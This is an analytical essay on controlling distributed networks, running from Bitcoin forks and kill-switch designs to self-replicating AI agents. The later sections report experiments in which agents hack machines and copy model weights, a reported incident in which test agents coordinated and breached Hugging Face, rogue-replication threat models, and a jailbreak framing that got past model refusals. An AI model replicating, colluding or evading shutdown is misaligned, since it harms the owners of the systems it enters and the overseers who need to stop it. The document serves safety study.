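Sending the change is usually quick. If every node passes a message to eight others that haven't seen it, the message reaches more than 10,000 nodes in five rounds.

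How many machines need to adopt an update depends on its purpose. A botnet operator who updates 95 per cent of the machines has lost little, but shutting down 95 per cent of a replicating network is not enough, because the network can regrow from the other 5 per cent. On a blockchain, nodes that keep the old rules may end up with a separate ledger.

### Steering a network from a few nodes

Control theory has a formal version of this problem. In *Controllability of Complex Networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many nodes someone must steer from outside to bring a whole network into any chosen state. They called these driver nodes. In their model each node i has a state xᵢ, a number that changes at the rate

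dxᵢ/dt = Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ + Σ bᵢₖuₖ,

where aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from node j to node i, uₖ is a signal from outside, and bᵢₖ is how strongly that signal acts on node i. The smallest number of driver nodes for a network of N nodes is

N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1).

Here |M*| is the size of the largest matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two share a start node or an end node. According to the review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), this theorem removes the need to search every combination of nodes. Apart from rare coincidences, the link strengths don't matter, so the calculation needs only a map of the links.

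Ten nodes in a row, each linked to the next, need only one driver because all nine links form a matching. A hub with links to nine outer nodes needs nine drivers, because every link starts at the hub and a matching can contain only one of them. The outer nodes all receive the same signal from the hub, so their states change in fixed proportions and can't be set independently by steering the hub.

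*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises the finding that sparse networks with very uneven link counts need the most drivers, while dense, even ones need few. Liu and his co-authors estimate that in some networks of genes that regulate each other, about 80 per cent of the nodes must be drivers. Part of the reason is that a node without incoming links must always be a driver. In a random network, 37 per cent of nodes have no incoming links when the average is one per node, but only 0.7 per cent when the average is five. *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree* (2014) adds that the share of drivers becomes vanishingly small if every node has more than two incoming and more than two outgoing links.

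Extra links also made Baran's mesh hard to break up. By this measure, a dense mesh without a centre is both tougher and easier to control than a sparse network built around hubs.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accepted the mathematics but disputed an assumption behind it. In the original model, a node that receives no signal keeps its state for ever. In most real nodes, the state fades. A nerve cell returns to its resting activity, for example, and molecules in a cell break down. Cowan's team therefore added a term −pᵢxᵢ to the equation, so that each node's state fades over a time of about 1/pᵢ. Mathematically, this term is a link from the node to itself. The N self-links form a matching of size N, so a single driver is enough for any network.

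Suppose that in the network with a hub, one outer node loses most of a signal within a minute and another within an hour. Ten minutes after a pulse from the hub, only the slower node still has much of it left. Someone can then use a suitable second pulse to bring the two nodes to any two chosen values.

A single driver in this sense is one independent signal, which may have to act on many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives the extreme case, where the signal acts directly on all n nodes. Cowan and colleagues showed that the signal only has to enter at a smallest set of nodes from which all the others can be reached by following links. In the example, that set is the hub alone.

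They didn't think anyone could run a power grid or a food web with one signal, because the signal might have to be impossibly strong and could hold only one quantity at a chosen level. They saw the single-driver result as a reason to distrust this way of counting, and preferred to ask how close a system is to being uncontrollable. They also conceded that ignoring the fading may be reasonable over short periods. The objection is still convincing. If adding one term reduces the answer from 80 per cent of the nodes to a single signal, the answer depends more on the model than on the network.

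Both models fit software poorly. A node that checks signatures ignores an unsigned command, however strong or well timed it is. An owner also doesn't usually need to put every node into a different state, since "stop" is the same order for all of them. As in the models, a path of links must still lead from the sender to every node. The theory doesn't cover whose orders the nodes accept, and the history of blockchains is a better guide to that.

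### Bitcoin's overflow bug, August 2010

Some changes to Bitcoin's rules require more people to install new software than others. A soft fork makes the rules stricter. Old nodes still accept blocks that follow the new rules, so a majority of the mining power can enforce the change even if nobody else upgrades. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbade. Old nodes reject the new blocks, so anyone who doesn't upgrade ends up on a separate ledger.

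On 15 August 2010 someone created about 184 billion bitcoins in a currency meant to have at most 21 million. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, the software didn't account for payments so large that their sum overflowed. Bitcoin stores amounts as 64-bit whole numbers, counted in hundred-millionths of a coin. Two payments of 92.2 billion coins each added up to more than this format can hold, so the total wrapped round to about minus 0.01 bitcoin. Nodes accepted the transaction because this total was less than the 0.5 bitcoin being spent.

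The developer Jeff Garzik pointed out the strange block on a forum at about 18:08 UTC, as Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) recounts. Satoshi Nakamoto added a fix to the source code at 21:35, according to LearnBitcoin, and a new version was out within five hours of the discovery. The fix was a soft fork. Miners who installed it built a branch without the bad block, while others kept extending the old one.

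The clean branch took the lead at block 74,691, 53 blocks after the bad one, and from then on even unpatched nodes followed it. That took about 15 hours according to LearnBitcoin, and just under 19 according to Bitcoin Institute. Either is fast for a network without an owner, but Bitcoin was small in 2010 and its inventor still wrote the software.

### The accidental split of March 2013

Bitcoin split in two on 11 March 2013 because version 0.8 of the software used a new database. The old database could lock only a limited number of entries, and when a miner produced a block with an unusually large number of inputs, many older nodes ran out of locks and rejected it. Andresen (2013), in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, explains that the lock limit had unintentionally become a rule about which blocks were valid. The rule was also inconsistent, because the number of locks a block needed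 depended on how each machine had arranged its files.

About 60 per cent of the computing power was on the branch with the large block, and older versions of the software were already displaying a warning that suggested upgrading. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* uses the developers' chat log to explain why they chose to return to the old branch instead of having everyone else upgrade. New nodes would accept either branch, but old nodes would never accept the large block, so everyone would end up on the old branch if it became the longer one. If the new branch won, merchants with old software would be stranded and exposed to double-spending.

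The developers recognised the split shortly after 23:00 and agreed on the downgrade about 40 minutes later. By then the operator of BTC Guild, a mining pool with 20 to 30 per cent of the computing power, had told them that he could tip the balance alone. Moving even 20 points from a branch with 60 per cent to the other would leave the first with 40. Andresen also credits a second pool, Slush, and notes that both pools gave up significant amounts of money. A few developers also had a key for signing alerts to every node, and they used it to tell miners to stop using version 0.8.

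The branch that was later abandoned led by as many as 13 blocks, Bitcoin Magazine reported at the time. The old branch overtook it after nearly eight hours, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50*, and 24 blocks on the abandoned branch became worthless. One user double-spent $10,000 to show it was possible.

Getting the remaining nodes to change took much longer. The developers released patches for new and old versions and planned two months of alerts to users who hadn't upgraded. On 16 August, five months after the split, the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes couldn't process, so those nodes could no longer follow the chain.

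People disagreed about whether the intervention was necessary. Buterin thought Bitcoin would have carried on without it, with some inconvenience for people who had to upgrade. Princeton CITP replied that many miners leave their machines unattended, so the split would have lasted for days and given thieves time to work out how to exploit it. Some miners might also have stayed on the smaller branch on purpose, because with a tenth of the competition they would have earned ten times as many coins, though those coins might soon have been worthless. There is a stronger case that the split would have caused days of confusion than that it would have been permanent.

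### Ethereum's fork after the DAO theft, 2016

Everyone in the 2013 split wanted a single ledger, but Ethereum's users disagreed about the goal after a theft in 2016. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The contract's rules kept the attacker from moving the money for several weeks, which gave users time to respond.

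Developers first proposed a soft fork to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use it to overload miners with unpaid work. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, a hard fork moved the money to a new contract from which investors could withdraw it. An informal vote weighted by holdings was about 87 per cent in favour of the fork, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

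Most miners and exchanges followed the fork. A minority objected that Ethereum had worked as designed, since the flaw was in the fund's contract, and that a ledger people could rewrite after a bad investment had little value. They kept the old rules and the unaltered history, and their branch became Ethereum Classic. Its small share of the mining power later made it cheap to attack, which left its users much less secure.

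### Bitcoin's move to quantum-resistant signatures

Bitcoin now needs a change that almost every coin owner must take part in. Owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built, could work out an owner's signing key from the matching public key. Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* that over 34 per cent of all bitcoins have a public key already visible on the ledger.

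In the *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* of 3 December 2026, nine developers promised to draft proposals for new Bitcoin signatures by the end of January 2027. They knew of no concrete attack and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* notes that the January deadline is only for drafts. Nobody has set an activation date, and a proposal for a new type of address has been a draft since December 2024.

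The developers were responding to a statement the American government had made the day before. The government said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, but called for faster upgrades, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Choosing a replacement isn't simple either. On 30 November Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking the standards, but it is a reason not to rush into a scheme that would take years to replace.

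The mining pool F2Pool, which had mined 17 per cent of the previous month's blocks, offered to support a post-quantum upgrade to Bitcoin if experts had thoroughly reviewed it (The Block, *F2Pool cofounder backs post-quantum bitcoin upgrade as developers target January proposals*, 2026). Its cofounder Chun Wang didn't think the threat from quantum computers was imminent. If the developers required 90 per cent of blocks to signal approval, as they did for the Taproot upgrade in 2021, a pool of that size could hold up the change by itself.

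However, miners can't move other people's coins to new addresses. Lopp and colleagues propose a timetable that would force owners to act. About three years after activation, nodes would reject payments to old-style addresses. Two years later, anyone spending coins with an old signature would also have to prove that they knew something a quantum computer couldn't work out, such as the secret from which their wallet had generated its keys. For some of the oldest coins, nobody knows of a suitable proof.

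Even if this plan had taken effect in December 2026, old signatures would have remained sufficient until about the end of 2031. The draft quotes estimates that a dangerous quantum computer could arrive between 2027 and 2030. Many coins belong to people who have lost their keys or died, so full adoption is impossible. Bitcoin's users will have to choose between letting whoever builds the computer take those coins and making some of them unspendable.

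| Change | Time to a decision | Time to take effect | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin overflow bug, 2010 | About 3.5 hours to a fix | 15 to 19 hours | All nodes followed the clean branch |
| Bitcoin split, 2013 | About 40 minutes | Nearly 8 hours | Unpatched nodes dropped off after 5 months |
| Ethereum after the DAO theft, 2016 | About a month | At the fork on day 33 | A minority never adopted it |
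| Bitcoin's quantum-resistant signatures | No decision yet | About 5 years after activation, under one draft | Lost keys can't move |

### How much power the developers and pools had

The two quick repairs depended on very few people. One programmer wrote the fix in 2010, and in 2013 a handful of developers and one or two pool operators decided what to do in a chat channel. Princeton CITP doubts that thousands of small miners could have coordinated a downgrade, since each would have waited for the others to move first. Bitcoin in 2013 had points of control that many of its users didn't know about, even though it had no single point of failure.

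These powers were weaker than a botnet operator's signing key. The developers could alert every node but couldn't make anyone downgrade, and BTC Guild's operator could choose which branch to mine but couldn't change what merchants' nodes accepted. Both had influence mainly because nearly everyone wanted the same outcome and trusted their judgement. The same developers had no comparable authority when Bitcoin's users later disagreed about how large blocks should be.

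An adversary could have used these positions to do harm. Someone who stole the alert key could have sent miners to the wrong branch, and a hostile pool operator could have kept the split going. Bitcoin's developers decided in 2016 to retire the alert system, partly because the key could be stolen. If the network split the same way again, they would have to reach people through ordinary websites and messages, which would make emergency repairs slower.

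### A message that only stops

Some designs try to avoid a single point of failure while still letting the network's owner stop it. The oldest is the stop packet at Xerox, which Shoch and Hupp built into every copy of their worm before they needed it. Either of them could send it alone, and it spread at the speed of the local network.

An adversary who captures such a signal can only stop the network, whereas a thief with Mozi's key could have installed any program on any of its devices. Stopping the network can still be serious if people depend on it. If the stop message had to be signed, an adversary would need the signing key even to halt the network.

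Jamming is the bigger weakness, because a copy that doesn't receive the message keeps running and replicating. If a stop message reached 99.9 per cent of the 80,000 nodes in the earlier epidemic example, the remaining 80 would grow back to 72,000 in about 23 days. If nodes miss the message by chance, the owner can send it again, and a second transmission would leave an average of 0.08 nodes running. But resending won't stop copies that someone has cut off from the owner or whose stop routine is damaged.

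### Permission that runs out

The owner can instead make nodes stop by default. Each node receives a signed permission with an expiry date and stops on that date unless it has received a new one. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described a similar mechanism for file servers in *Leases* (1989). A server grants a computer certain rights over a file for a short time, so if that computer crashes or loses contact, the server only has to wait for those rights to expire.

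With this design, an adversary who jams the signal stops the network rather than keeping it running. Suppose permissions last seven days and the owner renews them daily. To stop a node, the adversary has to block about a week of renewals in a row. If permissions last only an hour, a short power cut at the owner's office could stop everything. Longer permissions make the network harder to stop by jamming, but the owner also has to wait longer to shut it down.

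Replication is another reason to keep permissions short. In the epidemic example, a young network with plenty of free hosts grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, each day. If each new copy inherits its parent's expiry date, a network with seven-day permissions can still grow 16-fold after its last renewal before it stops. With 30-day permissions, it would fill nearly all its available hosts before it stopped. A designer can reduce this problem by using two permissions, a long one for running and a short one for making copies. A node that loses contact for a few days then keeps working but doesn't multiply.

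Someone who steals the renewal key can keep the network running after its owner has stopped sending permissions. The owner then needs another way to end it, such as a stop message signed with a different key. A stop message works quickly, and expiry shuts down any nodes the message misses.

Expiry also relies on accurate clocks. An attacker who can set a node's clock back can extend the node's permission indefinitely, and one who fully controls the node can delete the check. Expiring permissions therefore help with lost contact and forgotten copies, but much less against someone who has already broken in.

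### Machines that build only on instruction

Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, proposed a stricter arrangement for self-replicating machines. The mathematician John von Neumann had imagined a machine that carried a complete description of itself and a computer to follow it. Merkle's broadcast architecture, described in *Self Replicating Systems and Molecular Manufacturing* (1992), keeps both outside the machines. A transmitter sends each instruction to a large number of simple machines, which all carry it out at once. They can build copies of themselves while they receive instructions, but neither they nor their copies can do anything without them.

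The owner has about as much control as possible. The owner alone decides on a change, and every machine within range adopts it with the next instruction. The machines don't store a program, so there is nothing on them to patch.

But an adversary who captures the transmitter gets all of this too, including the power to have the machines build something else. Jamming the transmitter stops all production, so the broadcast architecture has the single point of failure that the other two designs tried to avoid. Extra transmitters protect against breakdowns, but each gives an adversary another way to take over the machines. The machines could check signatures, but they would then need memory and computing power, which Merkle had left out to make them small and simple.

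In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and K. Eric Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-moving replicators. The tiny machines can be fixed parts of a factory that needs outside instructions and specially prepared materials. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory on command, so production could still grow exponentially, but it couldn't replicate out of control by accident. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might still build dangerous replicators on purpose, which their design doesn't prevent.

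### Distance and doubling time

Signals can't travel faster than light. A radio message takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast the network replicates. If the network doubles every D days and takes T days to report a fault and receive an order, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the order arrives.

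The signal delay between Earth and the Moon doesn't matter for a lunar factory that needs a year to copy itself. On Mars, a network that doubled every hour would grow by about two-thirds in the roughly 45 minutes a signal takes to make the round trip when Mars is farthest from Earth. Around the nearest star, machines that doubled every year would multiply about 360-fold in the eight and a half years between a fault and the arrival of an order from Earth.

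T includes the time people need to decide, which on Earth is usually the larger part. Bitcoin's developers took about 40 minutes to agree in 2013, which was exceptionally quick. Code Red would have more than doubled in that time, and Slammer would have infected nearly every machine it could reach.

Distance affects the three designs differently. A stop message takes longer to arrive. An expiring permission lets a node stop without waiting for a new order, but the owner has to sign permissions far in advance. For machines near another star, a permission would have to still be valid more than four years after it left Earth. With the broadcast architecture, a steady stream of instructions can keep machines busy at any distance unless something unexpected happens. Machines on Mars that have to report back and wait for each answer could get only about 32 decisions a day when the planet is furthest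 from Earth.

### How strict the trade-off is

The owner of a network loses control by spreading authority over it, because every person who can refuse a change can also delay it, and some will never adopt it. Spreading the network over many machines doesn't by itself reduce the owner's control. One signed message was enough to disarm Mozi, and dense links between machines help an order spread.

If the owner can reliably stop every node with a signal, anyone who obtains the means to send that signal can stop them too, whatever the design. Designers can only choose what the signal can do, how many people it takes to send it, and what happens when it doesn't arrive.

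Different orders can require different numbers of signatures. With the five keys from the earlier example, a designer could let any one holder stop the network but require four signatures to change its software. The owners would then almost certainly keep the ability to stop it, and thieves would be very unlikely to be able to change its software. But a thief would be far more likely to be able to stop the network than if every order required three signatures, and the owners would be more likely to lose the ability to patch it.

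Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether a wrongful halt or a failure to stop would do more harm. For a payment system, a wrongful halt may be a disaster. If self-replicating machines are wrongly halted, their number stays the same and the owner can restart them, whereas a failure to stop them gets worse with every generation. Their builder should therefore usually accept the risk that someone else can switch them off.

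## Self-replicating AI agents

The worms and botnets described so far ran fixed programs. An AI agent can examine a machine, choose a way in and write new code for that machine. If the agent can also copy itself, patching one flaw no longer stops it, and defenders can't rely on studying one fixed design. But an agent needs far more hardware than an ordinary worm, and people can mislead it in ways that don't work on a fixed program.

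An agent consists of an AI model and a program that lets the model use a computer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually fill many gigabytes, and running a capable model requires a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with a suitable chip can run these open-weight models, and the developers can't switch them off.

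### A worm that chooses its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran 15 seven-day trials, each without human help after the start.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations, and 5.1 on average. The paper gives the share of the network under the worm's control as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure appears to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws identified.

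Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Failures usually happened because the model had chosen a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again from different copies. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time, though in practice some machines were much harder to take over than others.

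The worm spread more slowly than its predecessors. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Its early growth was also roughly linear, rather than exponential as in the epidemic model.

The worm's ability to use new information matters more than its speed. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. With access to the published descriptions of these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners had six months to install the patch that would have stopped Slammer, but they might have only days against a worm like this one. It can also exploit setup mistakes, such as default passwords, which no software patch fixes. A host therefore counts as immune only if it has no flaw the worm can use.

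Guan and colleagues planted at least one known flaw in every host, a density of flaws they call artificial. Nobody was defending the machines, which had no antivirus software, active firewall or other protection. The trials show that an agent can adapt to many kinds of vulnerable machine, but not that it could find the vulnerable ones in a mostly well-maintained network or survive once an administrator started looking for it.

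In the main trials, the worm's model also ran on a shared pool of GPUs, because the researchers didn't have enough chips to give each trial its own. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might spread more slowly if it had to start from a single GPU.

### Copying a whole model

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the complete process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a machine, copy a model's weights and supporting program onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well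 those models can install a model on a hacked machine, not whether they could escape from their developers.

| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
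| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

In the most striking run, the researchers gave one set of instructions to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

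Repeated tests give a better measure of how reliable such a chain is than a single success. The larger Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. If each copy had just one attempt, a chain of three would work about once in 1,000 tries. A copy with a 6 per cent success rate has to attempt about 17 targets on average to replace itself, compared with three at 33 per cent. Whether a population of agents grows therefore depends on how many suitable targets each copy can try before someone removes it.

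These targets also had no defensive layers. Each had one simple flaw, and the agents knew the targets' addresses in advance. Every target also had a GPU and enough storage. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding such machines on the Internet that are reachable and easy enough to break into.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a similar rise in ability. Air and colleagues report that success in its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute's RepliBench breaks replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power and staying on a machine. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. However, a model would reach that level with only a 7 per cent chance of success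 on each independent attempt. Completing all the parts in sequence is also harder than completing any one of them. If four independent steps each succeed 60 per cent of the time, all four will succeed only 13 per cent of the time.

The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, and both the worm and the Palisade agents had instructions to spread. These tests measure how well models can replicate when someone wants them to, and the results make a deliberate release by a criminal plausible. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent would start replicating on its own initiative.

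To survive outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to work for long periods without help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compared the estimated requirement, completing tasks that last weeks, with GPT-5, which could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more on the same measure, close to the limit of what METR's tests could detect. The gap has narrowed a lot, but 16 hours is still only about two working days.

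### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

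The agents coordinated in a decentralised way, sharing work that nobody had told them to share. Although they got into other companies' systems, the models that directed them ran on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled and could stop, so the hardware was not decentralised.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before the attack, but its staff didn't recognise how serious the problem was. The behaviour first emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage of the company's findings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided there was no need to stop the evaluation.

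The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The attack had ended a week earlier, so containment couldn't have interrupted it. OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The June warning and the containment fall outside those dates.

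The incident is evidence that agents can organise themselves and that their developer may react late. It isn't evidence that they were impossible to shut down, since that would have required them to copy working models onto machines that OpenAI didn't control.

### Why replicating agents might be hard to shut down

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) makes a well-known case for worrying about a population of AI agents that acquires computing power, copies itself to new servers and evades attempts to shut it down. Since any surviving copy could start the process again, authorities would have to find nearly every copy.

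*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that frontier models are small enough to run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors. If only a limited group had a dangerous model's weights, authorities might still be able to keep the weights from spreading. Once thousands of people had downloaded them, it could become effectively impossible to stop everyone from running the model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no party could enforce a shutdown across all the machines because no party has authority over them all. The same is true of most botnets. It didn't protect Sality, but Sality wasn't changing while its opponents prepared.

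*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes selection as a further danger. If copies differ, those that hide better or earn more money will leave more descendants, even if no agent plans this. Partial clean-ups could increase this danger by removing only the copies that are easiest to find.

### Chips, money and power

The strongest practical reply is that the agents need expensive hardware to run. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, running 1,000 copies, each on its own GPU, would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000, which would pay for three to six days.

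Agents could earn money through fraud, which is hard to prevent, but they would then have to spend it on computing power. Cloud companies can ask large customers who they are, and police can follow the payments. A large network would also use too much electricity to stay hidden for long. A GPU of this type uses up to about 400 watts, so a million of them would need up to about 400 megawatts for the chips alone, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

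These limits restrict large populations much more than small ones. A hundred copies would cost at most $4,800 a day and use less electricity than a small factory. Several agents can also share a GPU, and equally capable future models may need less hardware.

Guan and colleagues stress that when agents steal computing power, each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the victim pays. But these agents can run only on poorly protected GPU machines, and the owners of such expensive hardware have a reason to watch for unauthorized use.

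Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoided this limit. Copies on ordinary machines sent their queries to copies on GPU machines, so the worm could spread to hosts that couldn't run the model. The researchers conclude that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm. This is too strong, because only five of the 33 machines in their simulated company had GPUs. If defenders removed those five and cut the connection to any outside GPUs, the copies on the other 28 machines would have no model to use. Such a network can therefore depend heavily on a few nodes, contrary to the removal premise.

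### Detection and defenders' own AI

Replicating agents also leave more traces than older worms did. Slammer fitted into a single network packet, whereas the larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and takes at least 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues list other signs, including unusual GPU use, new model servers and scanning for targets.

They also explain why defenders might miss these signs. The agents varied how they transferred files and set up each copy, and companies that work with AI move large models around every day. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report they cite. That median covers ordinary intrusions, many by people trying to avoid detection. A program that fills a company's GPUs might attract attention sooner, but nobody has measured this, and Guan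 and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding.

Defenders can use AI as well. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws, and AI systems are already finding flaws in widely used software. Defenders have permission to examine their machines from the inside, and they usually have more computing power than a population of agents running on stolen GPUs. But they have to avoid breaking the systems they protect, and many owners never install available patches. Defenders' AI will probably help well-run organisations the most, so self-replicating agents would probably last longest on neglected machines, as Conficker did.

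### Whether agents can repair their own flaws

Sality's operator couldn't repair its protocol, but an AI agent might notice that it was losing contact with other copies and write a new protocol. Guan and colleagues saw a limited version of this in their worm. On several occasions it rewrote its own code after failed attempts, sometimes to get around a machine's security controls, although they hadn't told it to improve itself.

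This weakens any safeguard in the agent's own program. A stop command or an expiry date is of little use if a copy can delete it, whether on purpose or while trying to fix something else. The researchers therefore enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach it.

An agent can rewrite its program much more easily than its model. Editing a few lines of code takes minutes on any computer, but retraining a capable model takes data and far more computing power than running it. Copies may therefore have quite different programs but the same weights, with the same weaknesses. An input that reliably confuses one copy will probably confuse the others, and the agents can't easily patch this common-mode flaw.

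Self-replicating agents could replace their model with a different one. In some of the Palisade runs, agents chose on their own to download weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. But a population that depends on downloads is vulnerable to the download site's owner, who can remove the file or block the connection. A new model might also interpret the old instructions differently or refuse to follow them.

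An agent's ability to reason gives defenders another way to attack it. A signature check can reject an unauthorised command, but an agent also has to read text from the machines it enters, and that text can influence what it does next. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a self-replicating prompt spread among AI email assistants. In the Palisade tests, presenting a request as part of a security competition could get a model to do what it had otherwise refused. Defenders might leave text that persuades an agent to stop or to reveal where other copies are. Nobody seems to have tried this against a replicating population, and it might fail against well-designed agents, but the patching premise doesn't cover it.

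Agents can therefore escape Sality's particular problem but not shared flaws altogether, and being open to persuasion adds new ones.

### Whether altered copies can trust each other

Each time a copy changes itself, other copies find it harder to recognise. Comparing programs, as Bradley suggested for the lunar factory, would undo useful changes along with harmful ones. The copies would therefore need another way to tell an improved copy from one that defenders had captured.

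Copies couldn't reliably verify each other by comparing weights, because a captured machine could report the digest of the original weights while running something else, and a genuine model could be following new instructions. Giving every copy the same secret key would also fail, because anyone who captured one copy would have the key. A signing key for approving changes would bring back a point of control.

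Guan and colleagues had the same difficulty when observing their worm. Since it could change its own code, they checked each host directly instead of accepting the worm's logs as proof that it had spread. A copy judging another copy would have to do something similar. It could test the other copy's behaviour, but CrowdStrike's sinkholes passed Sality's behavioural tests by answering correctly.

The consequences are worst where copies depend on each other. A copy that sends its questions to a remote GPU machine acts on whatever answers it receives. If defenders took over that machine unnoticed, they could presumably tell the dependent copies to stop without breaking into any of them, but a malicious intruder could use the same access to give harmful orders.

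The agents at OpenAI coordinated, but this was easier for them because OpenAI had started them all and they could share one message board. Even so, about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack. Agents that work alone, as Slammer's copies did, don't need to trust each other, but they can't share discoveries or borrow GPUs, and each copy needs its own chip. A large population that changes quickly, works together closely and is hard to infiltrate would have to solve the membership problem, which no open network has done so far.

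### Three last resorts

In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a population had already spread around the world. He assumes an AI that threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its hardware, which goes far beyond anything in the experiments. He considers three responses and finds none reliable.

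**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside tenfold, and data centres may be similarly shielded. Each detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 detonations.

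Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate. Its electromagnetic pulses would also damage the electricity grids and communications that people need to fight the AI, so the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

**Shutting down the Internet.** The authorities could interfere with the system that routes traffic, disable the directory that translates names into addresses, or disconnect cables and exchange points. Most of the large network operators that control global routing are probably outside the United States. The directory looks easier to disable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would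 continue for about a day. An AI that knew the numerical addresses wouldn't need the directory.

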